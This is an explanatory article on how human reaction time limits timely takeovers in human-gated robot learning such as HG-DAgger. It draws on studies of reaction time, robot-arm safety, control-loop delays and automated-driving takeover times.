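# Human reaction time and timely takeover in supervised robot learning

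## What human gating asks of the supervisor

In human-gated robot learning, a person, the supervisor, watches a robot run by a partly trained program, the learner. The supervisor takes control when the robot errs and hands control back once the robot is out of trouble. These corrections become training data, so a takeover both rescues the robot and gives the learner an example of how to recover. For either to work, the supervisor has to notice the error, decide that it matters and move the controls before the error becomes irreversible.

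### Errors that feed on themselves

The method comes from imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task from recordings of a person doing it. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, engineers record what the person saw and did, then fit a function, called the policy, that predicts the person's actions from what they saw. The policy can match the recordings very well and still fail on the robot, because its actions determine its next inputs. For example, a slight steering error takes a car closer to the kerb than the human driver usually went. The recordings contain few examples from there, so the next error is likely to be bigger.

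*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the worst case for a policy learned from an expert's recordings. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the expert also visited. If errors stayed separate, a run of T steps would contain about Tε of them. But after the first error the robot may be in a situation the recordings don't cover, and it may then be wrong at every remaining step. The chance of a first error during the run is at most Tε, and that error can lead to up to T more wrong steps, so the expected number of extra wrong steps is at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 10 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if errors stayed separate. Some problems reach the bound, but many tasks will stay well below it.

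Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert demonstrates the task, and training on the demonstrations gives a first policy. That policy then helps to run the robot while the expert supplies, for every state the robot reaches, the action that the expert would have taken there. The new pairs join the old ones, training on the whole collection gives the next policy, and the cycle repeats. In round i the controls come from a mixture,

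$$\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i$$

which means that at each step the expert's action goes to the robot with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β. Usually β starts at 1 and falls towards 0, or drops to 0 straight after the first round. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, extra laps of plain demonstration did nothing for the cloned policy, because the laps were all alike and hardly ever showed a recovery. The DAgger policy stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds of one lap each.

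After enough rounds, DAgger's bound on the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on the states the learners visited. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and DAgger does far better than cloning, but if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u grows to the order of T and the theoretical advantage disappears. The bound therefore depends on whether errors are reversible, even before reaction time is considered.

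### The expert without a steering wheel

DAgger needs an expert who can identify the right action in any state the learner reaches. This is easy for a planning program but hard for people, mostly because they have to choose control inputs while they are not controlling the robot.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) describes problems with human labelling when training a small drone to fly between trees. After the first round, the learner flew the drone and the computer only recorded the pilot's joystick commands. Without seeing the drone respond, pilots could tell which way to turn but not how much, and they often turned too hard. If the drone suddenly swung towards a tree, the pilot's reaction time also delayed the labels, and the problem got worse as the drone flew faster. The team drew a line on the camera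 image to show roughly where the pilot's command would have taken the drone, and let pilots label the flight afterwards from a recording played at a third of the real speed.

The slow replay works only because the pilot's label has no immediate effect on the flight. Preventing crashes required live intervention, so pilots could take over or force an emergency landing. This was already human gating, but it was used only for safety. The training examples came from the stretches when the learner was still flying within a safe region.

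It is harder to say how much the missing feedback matters on its own. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Robots that learned only from the students' teleoperation (driving the arm with a game controller) succeeded about 60% of the time. Robots that learned from the same number of trajectories, two thirds of them labelled DAgger-style from video, succeeded about 40% of the time. Five participants then tried to reproduce, in the labelling interface, the commands they had just given by controller. Their labels correlated with those commands at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. The video ran at half speed, so slow reactions are unlikely to be the main explanation; people seem to label badly without feedback.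 But this was a small pilot study, and part of the gap probably arose because the DAgger-style robots also spent time in awkward states that are harder to learn from.

Giving the expert some of the control, with β above 0, causes a different problem. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a weighted coin toss then decides at every time step whose action the robot executes. The car responds to the expert's steering only some of the time, which feels like a sluggish actuator. People are sensitive to small delays and either adapt to them or overcorrect, as pilots do when they chase an aircraft's motion and set it oscillating. The recordings then contain behaviour that the expert would never show in an ordinary car. Switching can even destabilise a vehicle that either policy alone would keep stable. A higher β reduces the problem, but at β = 1 the method is behavioural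 cloning again, with its compounding errors. Kelly and colleagues hypothesise that the perceived lag made DAgger unstable in their later training rounds, but they did not isolate its effect.

### The HG-DAgger loop

Their alternative keeps DAgger's cycle of driving, collecting and retraining, but lets the supervisor, rather than a coin flip, decide who is in control. Training starts from ordinary demonstrations and a first cloned policy. The learner then drives while the supervisor watches. When the supervisor sees that the robot has entered a part of the state space that looks unsafe, they take over (in the test car, by turning the steering wheel). The supervisor then has sole control, steers back to a safe and stable state, and returns control to the learner (in the car, by pressing a button). After several such runs, the learner trains again on everything collected so far.

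Formally, let $x_t$ be the state at time step t, and let the permitted set $\mathcal{P}$ hold the states that the supervisor judges safe enough for the learner to keep control. The gate is

$$g(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_t \notin \mathcal{P}]$$

which is 1 when the state lies outside the permitted set and 0 when it lies inside. The policy that actually runs the robot in round i is

$$\pi_i = g\,\pi_H + (1-g)\,\pi_{N_i}$$

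Here $\pi_H$ is the human supervisor and $\pi_{N_i}$ the current learner (N for novice). Since g is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero, so the human and the learner never share the controls. The learner gets only an observation $o_t$, such as distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles. Kelly and colleagues assume the supervisor observes the full state $x_t$, but a person watching a robot through a camera sees less than that.

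HG-DAgger stores only the pairs of observation and supervisor's action from steps at which g = 1, whereas DAgger collects a label for every state the robot visits. It therefore keeps the recoveries and discards the learner's own driving, including the seconds that led up to the takeover, though it does log the learner's uncertainty at each takeover to set a risk threshold. In exchange, the supervisor gets uninterrupted control with normal feedback, which Kelly and colleagues expect to produce better action labels. This seems reasonable given the evidence from drones and robot arms. But human gating also brings back the problem that slow replay had removed, since nobody can run a live takeover at a third of the speed.

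### A gate with no delay in it

If the state is inside the permitted set through step 9 and outside it at step 10, g changes from 0 to 1 at step 10, and the supervisor chooses the action at that same step. The formula has no term for the time the supervisor needs to see the error, decide what to do, and move a hand.

A human gate would look more like $g_d(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_{t-d} \notin \mathcal{P}]$, where d is the supervisor's response time in steps, which in practice varies from one takeover to the next. For d steps after leaving $\mathcal{P}$, the learner is still driving, in the region where the supervisor least wants it to. The tree-dodging drone flew at up to 1.5 metres per second on about ten commands a second. At that speed, a half-second delay means five more commands from the learner and 75 centimetres of flight, or two and a half times the width of the drone. Those five steps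 never reach the training data, because recording begins only when the supervisor has control. Researchers often leave out this delay. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) write in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that earlier work on imperfect experts assumed takeovers come immediately after errors.

If the permitted set is supposed to contain only states that really are safe, the formula is right only for a supervisor with a response time of zero. Kelly and colleagues define the set by the supervisor's judgement, so one could argue that the state leaves it exactly when the supervisor acts, with no delay. But then the gate is correct by definition, whether or not it is safe, because the set can include states from which a crash is already certain. A skilled supervisor probably draws the line early enough to absorb the delay. That requires forecasting what the learner will do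 over the next half second or so, which is hard because the learner is unreliable and changes with every round of training.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the human expert for safety during training, and in a footnote they exclude domains where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations". They do not give a figure for "quickly". Their road trials could not provide one, because the obstacle cars were simulated and a separate safety driver monitored the real car.

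At least one later task seems to fit the footnote. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms with live human corrections, but made an exception for a task in which a robot whips a single block out of a Jenga tower. For that task they started from 30 recorded demonstrations, because they considered human feedback during training impractical and unsuited to it. They do not mention reaction time as such, but a supervisor could probably do little useful by taking over once the whip is moving.

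### What a takeover is meant to prevent

Reinforcement-learning methods, in which the robot also learns from rewards for its own attempts, now use the same kind of takeover. Luo and colleagues liken theirs to HG-DAgger's, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, adopt human-gated DAgger for robots that fold laundry and make espresso. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), such systems generally still rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. Robot gating, in which the system decides when to ask for help, would relieve the operator of part of this work. In all of these systems, the supervisor may be trying to prevent injury or damage, a failed task, or poor training data, and how late a takeover can come depends on which of these the supervisor is trying to prevent.

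For injury and damage, the time limit is physical. Once a car is too close to an obstacle, no input can prevent the collision. Task failure has a limit too, but missing it is much less serious. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) cover both concerns with one rule, telling their operator to step in when the motion is likely to cause failure, damage or an unrecoverable departure from the task. In one of their tasks, the robot has to fit a lid into an opening, one edge before the other. The wrong order counts as a failure because it could damage the parts, so the two limits nearly coincide. If the robot merely goes off course while routing a cable, stepping in too late only loses the attempt. Sometimes there is hardly a limit at all. Luo and colleagues also list as a reason for stepping in a robot stuck in a behaviour that it would take a long time to leave by itself, where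 a two-second delay by the supervisor only wastes that time.

A takeover can succeed on the other counts and still produce poor training data. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes control just before the crash, the robot is unharmed, but the learner sees how to avoid a tree and possibly not how to stay on the path. Earlier and longer takeovers are not always better. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and completing the task, because the learner then overestimates how good its own situation was and training can become unstable. In their experience, the policy improves faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. They offer this as practical advice, without a controlled comparison, and it is hard to combine with the wide safety margin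 that a supervisor with slow reactions would need.

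## From the robot's first error to the supervisor's input

The delay that HG-DAgger's gate leaves out is really several delays added together. Response time runs from the first visible sign of an error to the moment when the supervisor's input changes the robot's motion, and a rough way to divide it is

$$T = T_{\text{display}} + T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{judge}} + T_{\text{choose}} + T_{\text{move}} + T_{\text{machine}}$$

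If the supervisor watches through a camera, the picture first has to reach the screen. The supervisor then has to notice a change, judge whether it is an error, choose a correction and move a hand to the controls. Finally, the robot's software has to carry out the command. People overlap some of these steps, for example by reaching for a joystick while still deciding what to do, so the total delay isn't strictly the sum of the steps. Separating them is still useful because each step is delayed by different things, so a faster video link won't help a supervisor who can't tell whether the gripper has missed.

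### Simple and choice reactions

The shortest human delay is simple reaction time, the time a person needs to make one fixed response to one expected signal. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, measured something close to it with an industrial robot. Nine people aged 64 to 75 and four in their early twenties held an emergency-stop button and pressed it when the robot suddenly started to move. They took 254 milliseconds on average when they only had to watch, and 356 when they also had to read numbers aloud from a screen. These times are near the best case, since everybody knew that the robot would soon move and that any movement was the signal to press.

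A supervisor usually has more than one possible response. Hick's law, which the British psychologist William Edmund Hick published in 1952, relates reaction time to the number n of equally likely alternatives:

$$T = b \log_2(n+1)$$

Each doubling of the number of alternatives adds roughly the same amount of time. If b is 0.15 seconds (a plausible value, used only for illustration), going from two alternatives to eight adds about 0.24 seconds. The effect shrinks with practice and when the signal makes the right response obvious, as when a driver steers left to avoid an obstacle on the right. An emergency stop gives the supervisor only one possible response, so it should be the fastest way to intervene, but it doesn't show the learner how to recover.

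People also choose corrections badly. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) recorded eight people correcting a simulated robot arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the user can push in several directions. To make timely corrections easier, participants controlled only the position of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper, not rotation. Even so, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. A separately trained reference program scored the actions, which probably makes people look worse than they were, because someone who grasps an object from the other side may have a good plan that the program doesn't share.

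### Reactions to a dangerous robot arm

Most of the early measurements come from industrial safety, where the worry was a worker standing next to a robot arm to program or repair it. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided the worker's reaction into perception, decision and hand movement. They put perception at 50 to 200 milliseconds in ordinary conditions, and longer when the arm is slow, small or hard to see against its background, or when the worker is busy with something else. For the hand they used Fitts' law, which relates movement time to the distance D of a target and its size S:

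$$T_{\text{move}} = I_m \log_2\left(\frac{D}{S} + 0.5\right)$$

with $I_m$ between about 70 and 120 milliseconds. A stop button 5 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres from the hand would take between 0.19 and 0.32 seconds to reach.

In their model, the worker can respond too late or not at all. An arm at distance d approaching at speed v makes contact after d/v seconds, so a response that takes longer is too late. The worker does not respond at all after wrongly deciding that the movement is harmless. The probability of injury is the sum of the probabilities of these two failures. An average of recorded response times covers only people who responded, so it can be short even when many errors went unnoticed. In a preliminary experiment by Fukaya, people who had to hear a small robot start up from half a metre away pressed the button after 0.89 seconds on average, but that average leaves out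 the 30% of trials in which they never noticed the movement.

Helander and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment with nine men. An arm moved back and forth to a target 20 to 30 times per trial, and on three randomly chosen movements it went past the target. The men had to hit a palm button when this happened. They took about 400 milliseconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second, about 310 at 25, and about 250 at 45. They reacted faster when the arm moved faster, but it still travelled further before it stopped (10.9 centimetres at the highest speed, compared with 6 at the lowest).

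An average reaction time is also a poor basis for a safety distance. Helander and colleagues describe an earlier Japanese experiment in which people pressed a button to make a robot rise, but it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to hit the stop button, and the mean plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds. An arm moving at 14 centimetres per second covers about 7 centimetres in the average time and almost 20 in the longer time. The Japanese guideline of 14 centimetres per second for robots during programming seems to have come from this experiment. Helander and colleagues call the 25 centimetres per second in the American and international standards "clearly arbitrary".

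### Why ambiguous errors take longer

All of these experiments used errors that were easy to define. The robot moved when it should have been still, or it went past a known point. Someone supervising a learning robot has to decide whether a slightly odd approach to a mug is the start of a failure or a different way of picking it up.

Psychologists often describe such decisions with evidence accumulation models. The brain collects noisy evidence over time, and the person responds when the total reaches a threshold. If the evidence grows at an average rate r, the threshold is a, and the steps outside the decision (seeing, moving the hand) take $t_0$, then with little noise

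$$T \approx t_0 + \frac{a}{r}$$

When a robot drops a box, evidence of the error builds up quickly (r is high) and the decision takes almost no time. When a gripper closes slightly to one side of a pipe, r stays low until the gripper lifts and the pipe stays on the table. Halving r doubles the decision time. A cautious supervisor can lower the threshold a, which speeds up the response but causes more unnecessary takeovers.

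The pilot data from Helander and colleagues are fairly consistent with this explanation. A straight line through the overrun distances at the lowest and highest speeds gives an overrun of about 3.5 centimetres plus 0.16 seconds times the arm's speed. The men may have needed to see the arm about 3.5 centimetres past the target before they were sure, and then taken a fixed 0.16 seconds to respond. This is speculative, since it rests on nine men and a line through two points, and 0.16 seconds is very quick for a hand movement. But it would explain why the men reacted more slowly to the slower arm, which took longer to cover the 3.5 centimetres.

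How much evidence should a person want before acting? Helander and colleagues take their answer from signal detection theory, which treats the decision as a choice between "dangerous" and "safe" on uncertain evidence. The best criterion is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence must be under danger than under safety:

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times g$$

Here p is the share of movements that are unsafe, and g is the ratio of what is at stake on safe movements (mainly the loss from a needless stop) to what is at stake on dangerous ones. If g is 1, β is 4 when one movement in five is unsafe and 99 when one in a hundred is. A supervisor who follows the theory should therefore demand more evidence as the learner improves, and will probably respond more slowly to the remaining errors, even without fatigue. The real effect is likely to be smaller because, as Helander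 and colleagues note, people tend to choose criteria less extreme than the theoretical optimum. They also warn that pressure to keep a production line moving can push the criterion too high. Someone collecting robot data against a quota may face similar pressure.

Zhu and colleagues build a version of accumulation into their model of the supervisor. Each action of the learner has a cost $c^*$ in the supervisor's judgement, and the supervisor takes over when the total over the last w steps exceeds a threshold:

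$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

With a threshold of 1, an error of 0.1 per step triggers a takeover on the eleventh step. A single action with an error above 1 triggers one immediately, so the model still has no fixed delay for the supervisor to see the error and move. Because the window is limited, the modelled supervisor can also let a small error continue forever. With w = 30, a steady error of 0.03 per step never adds up to more than 0.93. Most real errors get worse until someone notices, but a robot that is always slightly off could plausibly go unnoticed.

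Later measurements with robots show that response time depends heavily on what counts as a response. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, filmed people's faces while a robot arm unpacked two boxes and dropped the second. The first visible change in expression came 0.5 seconds after the error on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. But because some errors unfold slowly, the people coding the video started the clock only when they were completely certain that the error was occurring. In a follow-up with a sorting task, one participant's face changed before that moment. Response time in robot supervision is measured from the first visible sign of the error, so the delay would be longer than 0.5 seconds by that measure. It also wouldn't include the time a supervisor needs to reach the controls after a change of expression.

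Spoken reports took far longer. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025), people built a bench with a robot that handed them pipes, then told it which objects to pack into which boxes. The robot sometimes missed a pipe, brought the wrong one, or put a jar of nuts in with the office supplies. Participants who had to report errors themselves took 11.2 seconds on average in the assembly task and 6.7 seconds in the packing task. They were collaborators with work of their own, so these figures would overstate the delay for a dedicated supervisor. Some also had reasons to hold back. One participant in the comparison group hadn't planned to mention an error, doubting that the robot could fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong. Even so, people can take much longer to act on an error than the half second in which their faces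 react to it.

### Hands, screens and control loops

How quickly a supervisor responds depends partly on where they keep their hands. In another of Fukaya's preliminary tests, people rested one hand on the robot's arm and pressed a key with the other when they felt the robot start to move. They took 390 milliseconds with the second hand already on the key and 718 with it away from the key. When they were also reading a book and had to wait two or three minutes for the movement, the times were 608 and 922 milliseconds. Reaching for the key added a little over 0.3 seconds in both conditions, about what Fitts' law would predict for a small or distant button. The reading and the longer wait together added another 0.2 seconds.

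People in these tests also reacted faster to touch than to sight (494 milliseconds against 612 at the same distance), probably because a moving arm pushes on the hand whether or not the person is paying attention. Supervisors of robot learning usually can't feel the robot. The two-armed setup that Teegavarapu and colleagues used for some tasks may be an exception. In it, a pair of leader arms copies the robot's movements, and the supervisor takes over by grasping them. A supervisor resting their hands on the leader arms might feel an error as well as see it, but nobody seems to have timed this.

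Every millisecond of display delay adds to a supervisor's response time, but this effect can be hard to see in teleoperation studies. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot remotely with different amounts of delay. Their speed and accuracy first dropped significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Those drivers compensated for delay by slowing down, which a supervisor cannot do while the learner is in control, so the result does not show that a 200-millisecond delay is harmless in supervision. At 25 centimetres per second, such a delay means that the robot is already 5 centimetres further on than the picture shows. The camera adds a little more delay even on a perfect connection, since at 30 frames per second a new image arrives only every 33 milliseconds.

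After the person has acted, the software still has to respond. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) studied this with a robot arm that descended towards an egg. Participants pressed a button to stop the arm as close to the egg as possible without touching it. The button changed a signal that a learning program read, and the program then had to choose the stop action. A conventional program reads the signal, chooses an action, updates what it has learned from the previous step, and only then acts. The researchers compared it with a version that acts first and learns afterwards, and they added 50 milliseconds to each to simulate a learning step that needs more computation. Four people took part, with 80 runs for each program. The conventional program failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the reordered one,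 which did about as well as a hard-wired stop.

In any control loop that checks for input once every P milliseconds, a button press at a random moment waits P/2 on average before the program detects it. If the program then spends another P milliseconds learning before it acts, the average delay is 1.5P. When P is 50, that is 75 milliseconds instead of 25. The extra 50 milliseconds is small compared with the human part of the response, and it probably broke so many eggs only because the participants were trying to stop as late as they could, which left almost no margin.

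Larger delays are possible in robots that plan several actions at once. Many current policies output a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy runs again. In the two-armed tasks of Teegavarapu and colleagues, a pretrained vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot motions) produced chunks of 32 actions, and a second, smaller policy adjusted them 8 at a time. Their procedure lets the supervisor take over in the middle of a chunk, so the chunk adds no delay. If a system checked for the supervisor's input only between chunks, then, assuming ten actions per second, it could respond up to 0.8 seconds late with chunks of 8 and up to 3.2 seconds late with chunks of 32. Anyone who reports chunk length as a safety-relevant number should therefore also report how often the controller checks for human input.

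A display delay of 0.1 seconds, Fukaya's 0.72 seconds for a hand that starts away from the key, and the conventional program's 75 milliseconds add up to about 0.9 seconds. This total assumes an unmistakable error that the person expects, with one possible response. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends bounding the handover delay in human takeover and giving the robot a safe way to wait if the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin. Engineers can bound the delays from the display and the control loop, but it is much harder to see how they could bound the time the supervisor takes to make a judgement.

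### Takeovers that follow stalled progress

Participants in reaction-time experiments know in advance what the signal is, but the eight participants in *Q-OIL* had to decide for themselves what warranted a takeover. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded time steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues wanted to know whether people react to single bad actions, as many simulated supervisors do.

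To find out, they trained a reference policy for each task, together with a value function $V^*$ that estimates how close a state is to success. If people react to single bad actions, the robot's actions just before a takeover should look worse than its actions at other times. They hardly did. What distinguished the takeovers better was progress over the last k steps. People tended to step in when the value had levelled off or fallen, that is, when

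$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

for some small threshold δ. On held-out data, a model based on this rule had a precision of 0.175 and a recall of 0.606. In other words, it caught about 61% of the moments at which people intervened, but fewer than one in five of the moments it picked out were real interventions. A model based on single bad actions did worse on both counts, with a precision of 0.114 and a recall of 0.449. Random guessing at the observed rate scored 0.084 on each.

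Recent progress predicts takeovers better than the latest action does, but neither predicts them well. The study was also small, and its participants, who already knew how to teleoperate robots, worked in a simulation, where there was no physical danger and a stalled robot was about the worst possible outcome. Someone watching a real arm swing towards a glass or a colleague might well respond to a single movement. The protocol may also have contributed to the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making insufficient progress. If the instructions used similar words, it isn't surprising that progress predicted takeovers.

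Another, simpler explanation is that people were reacting to single bad actions, but late. Suppose the robot knocks a can sideways and the supervisor takes over ten steps later. By then the robot's current action may look reasonable, while its progress over the last ten steps looks poor. A model of recent progress would therefore predict this takeover, while a model that considers only the current action would fail to predict it. Teegavarapu and colleagues mention that corrections can lag behind the robot's behaviour, but they compare their model with one that has no lag. A fairer test would let the single-action model use the action from one typical response time earlier. So far, the data support the claim that takeovers depend on the recent past, but do not show how much of this is judgement and how much is delay.

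### Waiting on purpose

Part of the time before a takeover is deliberate waiting, not reaction time. The supervisor has seen the problem and knows what to do, but holds back because the robot may recover on its own.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels. The robot's behaviour was prerecorded, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened by placing a waypoint on the map. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users. Participants' comments suggest that the more experienced users were waiting deliberately, not reacting more slowly. One intermediate user reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes frees itself in that time. An experienced user who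 intervened thought afterwards that a little more patience might have made it unnecessary.

The study's reference point for a well-timed intervention was the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds, so a person who responded within one second would have counted as early. The robot also explored more ground after interventions by intermediate and experienced users than after those by novices, whose help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. This doesn't prove that patience was the reason, because experienced users also placed better waypoints, and there were only five of them. Each participant could also intervene only once per mission, which is a good reason to wait. Most importantly, a robot stuck in a tunnel doesn't get closer to a collision while its supervisor waits.

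Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, offer a way to think about the choice. In their model, the probability that a person takes over in state s is

$$P = \Phi\left(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_r)] - c\right)$$

where $Q(s,a_h)$ is the value of the action the person would take, the middle term is the value the person expects from the robot's action, and c is the effort of intervening. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Their example is a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. If the jar is glass, the difference in value is large and the person steps in. If it's plastic, the person may let the robot carry on. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so a supervisor who predicts the robot well can take over before the error happens, and one who trusts it too much will hold back when they shouldn't. The model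 has no clock in it, however. It describes whether a person wants to take over, and the physical response still has to follow.

Deliberately waiting to intervene is risky when the robot is moving towards something. Waiting does save time later, because the supervisor has already noticed the error and can have a correction ready with a hand on the controls. But the display, the hand and the machine still need a few tenths of a second after the supervisor decides to take over, so a decision made at the last moment when the robot could still be saved comes too late.

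Zhu and colleagues saw both kinds of delay when human experts supervised their simulated agents. Several times the expert was too slow. At other times a mistake was visibly building up, and the expert may have waited to give the agent a chance to recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Their model uses a single threshold α for both kinds of delay, so a distracted expert and a patient one look the same in the data. They estimate α by asking the expert after the takeover, reasoning that people generally know in hindsight roughly how late they were. They could also ask why the takeover was late. A supervisor who waited on purpose can change that habit, but one who didn't see the error in time probably needs a slower robot or a better view of it.

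## Takeover times measured in automated driving

Robot-learning papers rarely report how long a takeover took, but driving researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, nearly all of them in simulators. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a mock car while the automation steers and controls the speed. The volunteer may have to watch the road or do another task, such as reading or typing on a phone. The car then meets something the automation can't handle, such as two crashed vehicles in its lane. Usually it issues a takeover request, which is a sound, light or vibration that tells the driver to take control. The takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) gives the most common threshold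 as 2 degrees of steering or 10% of pedal travel, whichever comes first. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car hits the obstacle or reaches some other limit of the automation.

Results also depend on how closely the driver is supposed to be watching. On SAE International's scale of driving automation, a Level 2 driver must watch the road constantly and step in unprompted if necessary, while a Level 3 driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. A supervisor under human gating has much the same role as a Level 2 driver, but most of the experiments concern Level 3, so their averages don't apply directly to such a supervisor.

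### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies provided 520 mean takeover times, each for one experimental condition. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The range is so wide partly because the tasks were very different. In one experiment near the fast end, participants only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest mean came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so participants had no reason to hurry. Ayoub and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that every other mean was 8.7 seconds or less.

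Zhang and colleagues analysed the collection in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of a single change but leaves only 4 to 17 studies for each comparison. They also correlated 18 features of the experiments with the mean takeover times across all studies. This uses far more data, but the features tend to occur together (older volunteers, for instance, more often sat in the better simulators). Finally, they fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each feature while allowing every study its own baseline:

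$$\ln(T) = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + \text{study term} + \text{residual}$$

T is the mean takeover time, and each x is 1 if a condition has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Because the model predicts the logarithm of T, each feature multiplies the takeover time by a fixed factor. Holding a device (b = 0.231) makes the takeover time about 26% longer.

The table shows the main effects in seconds. The model's figures are changes from or to a baseline of 2.15 seconds. That baseline is for a Level 3 driver who is doing a hands-free visual task and hears a request in an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider.

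| Change | Average difference within studies | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Hands-free visual task instead of none | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49* | +0.43 |
| Some request instead of none | −0.58 | not in the model |
| Request with sound instead of a purely visual one | −1.41* | −0.51 (sound against no sound) |
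| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | not in the model |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54* | not in the model |

\* Five or fewer studies.

The two methods give the same direction for every effect that both cover, but not always the same size. The 1.41-second figure for sound comes from very few studies, and the model's 0.51 seconds is probably closer to the gain in an ordinary car. Vibration also helps. Sound and vibration probably work because a driver who is looking elsewhere can miss a light but will usually hear a sound or feel the seat shake. In *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, all participants received both a sound and a visual warning on the central console, and half reported not seeing the visual one. An experiment for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, also found that the most effective requests included a non-visual component.

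Drivers holding a device take over more slowly because they have to put it down first. In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, moving the arms from the other task to the steering wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the request. This agrees with Fukaya's robot tests, where people took 0.3 seconds longer if their hand started away from the key. A robot supervisor avoids this delay by already holding the controller used to take over.

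The overall average includes many takeovers by drivers who had already had one or two that day, because most of the studies (92 of the 129) tested the same people in several conditions. A driver's first takeover in months would probably be slower than this average. Robot supervisors may take over dozens of times in a session, so times from practised drivers are more relevant to them.

Averages also hide the slow responses that cause accidents. Across 397 conditions, the mean takeover time correlated at 0.82 with its standard deviation, so takeover times tended to vary more in conditions where they were longer on average. Response times have a long tail on the slow side. In the 14 studies that reported both, the mean was about 12% higher than the median. The true tail is longer still, because these averages, like Fukaya's, leave out anyone who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues say their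 results cannot establish how much time is safe.

A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), examined 100 articles from 2010 to 2025. Its average of 2.72 seconds comes from the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which is one of those articles. Liang and colleagues chose not to calculate a new average, so the figure still describes research up to 2018. They also describe the data as 520 takeover cases, although each of the 520 numbers is the average of a whole condition. Their review is more useful for comparing takeover times with the time that the experiments allowed.

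### Why drivers with more time take longer

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. Ayoub and colleagues estimate that each extra second of time budget adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, and note that the effect may disappear when the budget is short. Results vary a lot among the experiments that Liang and colleagues compiled. One team raised the budget from 5 to 7 seconds, and the mean takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds. Another raised it from 4 to 7 seconds and saw almost no change (1.75 and 1.79 seconds). A third tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recorded takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, so the effect seems to level off at longer budgets.

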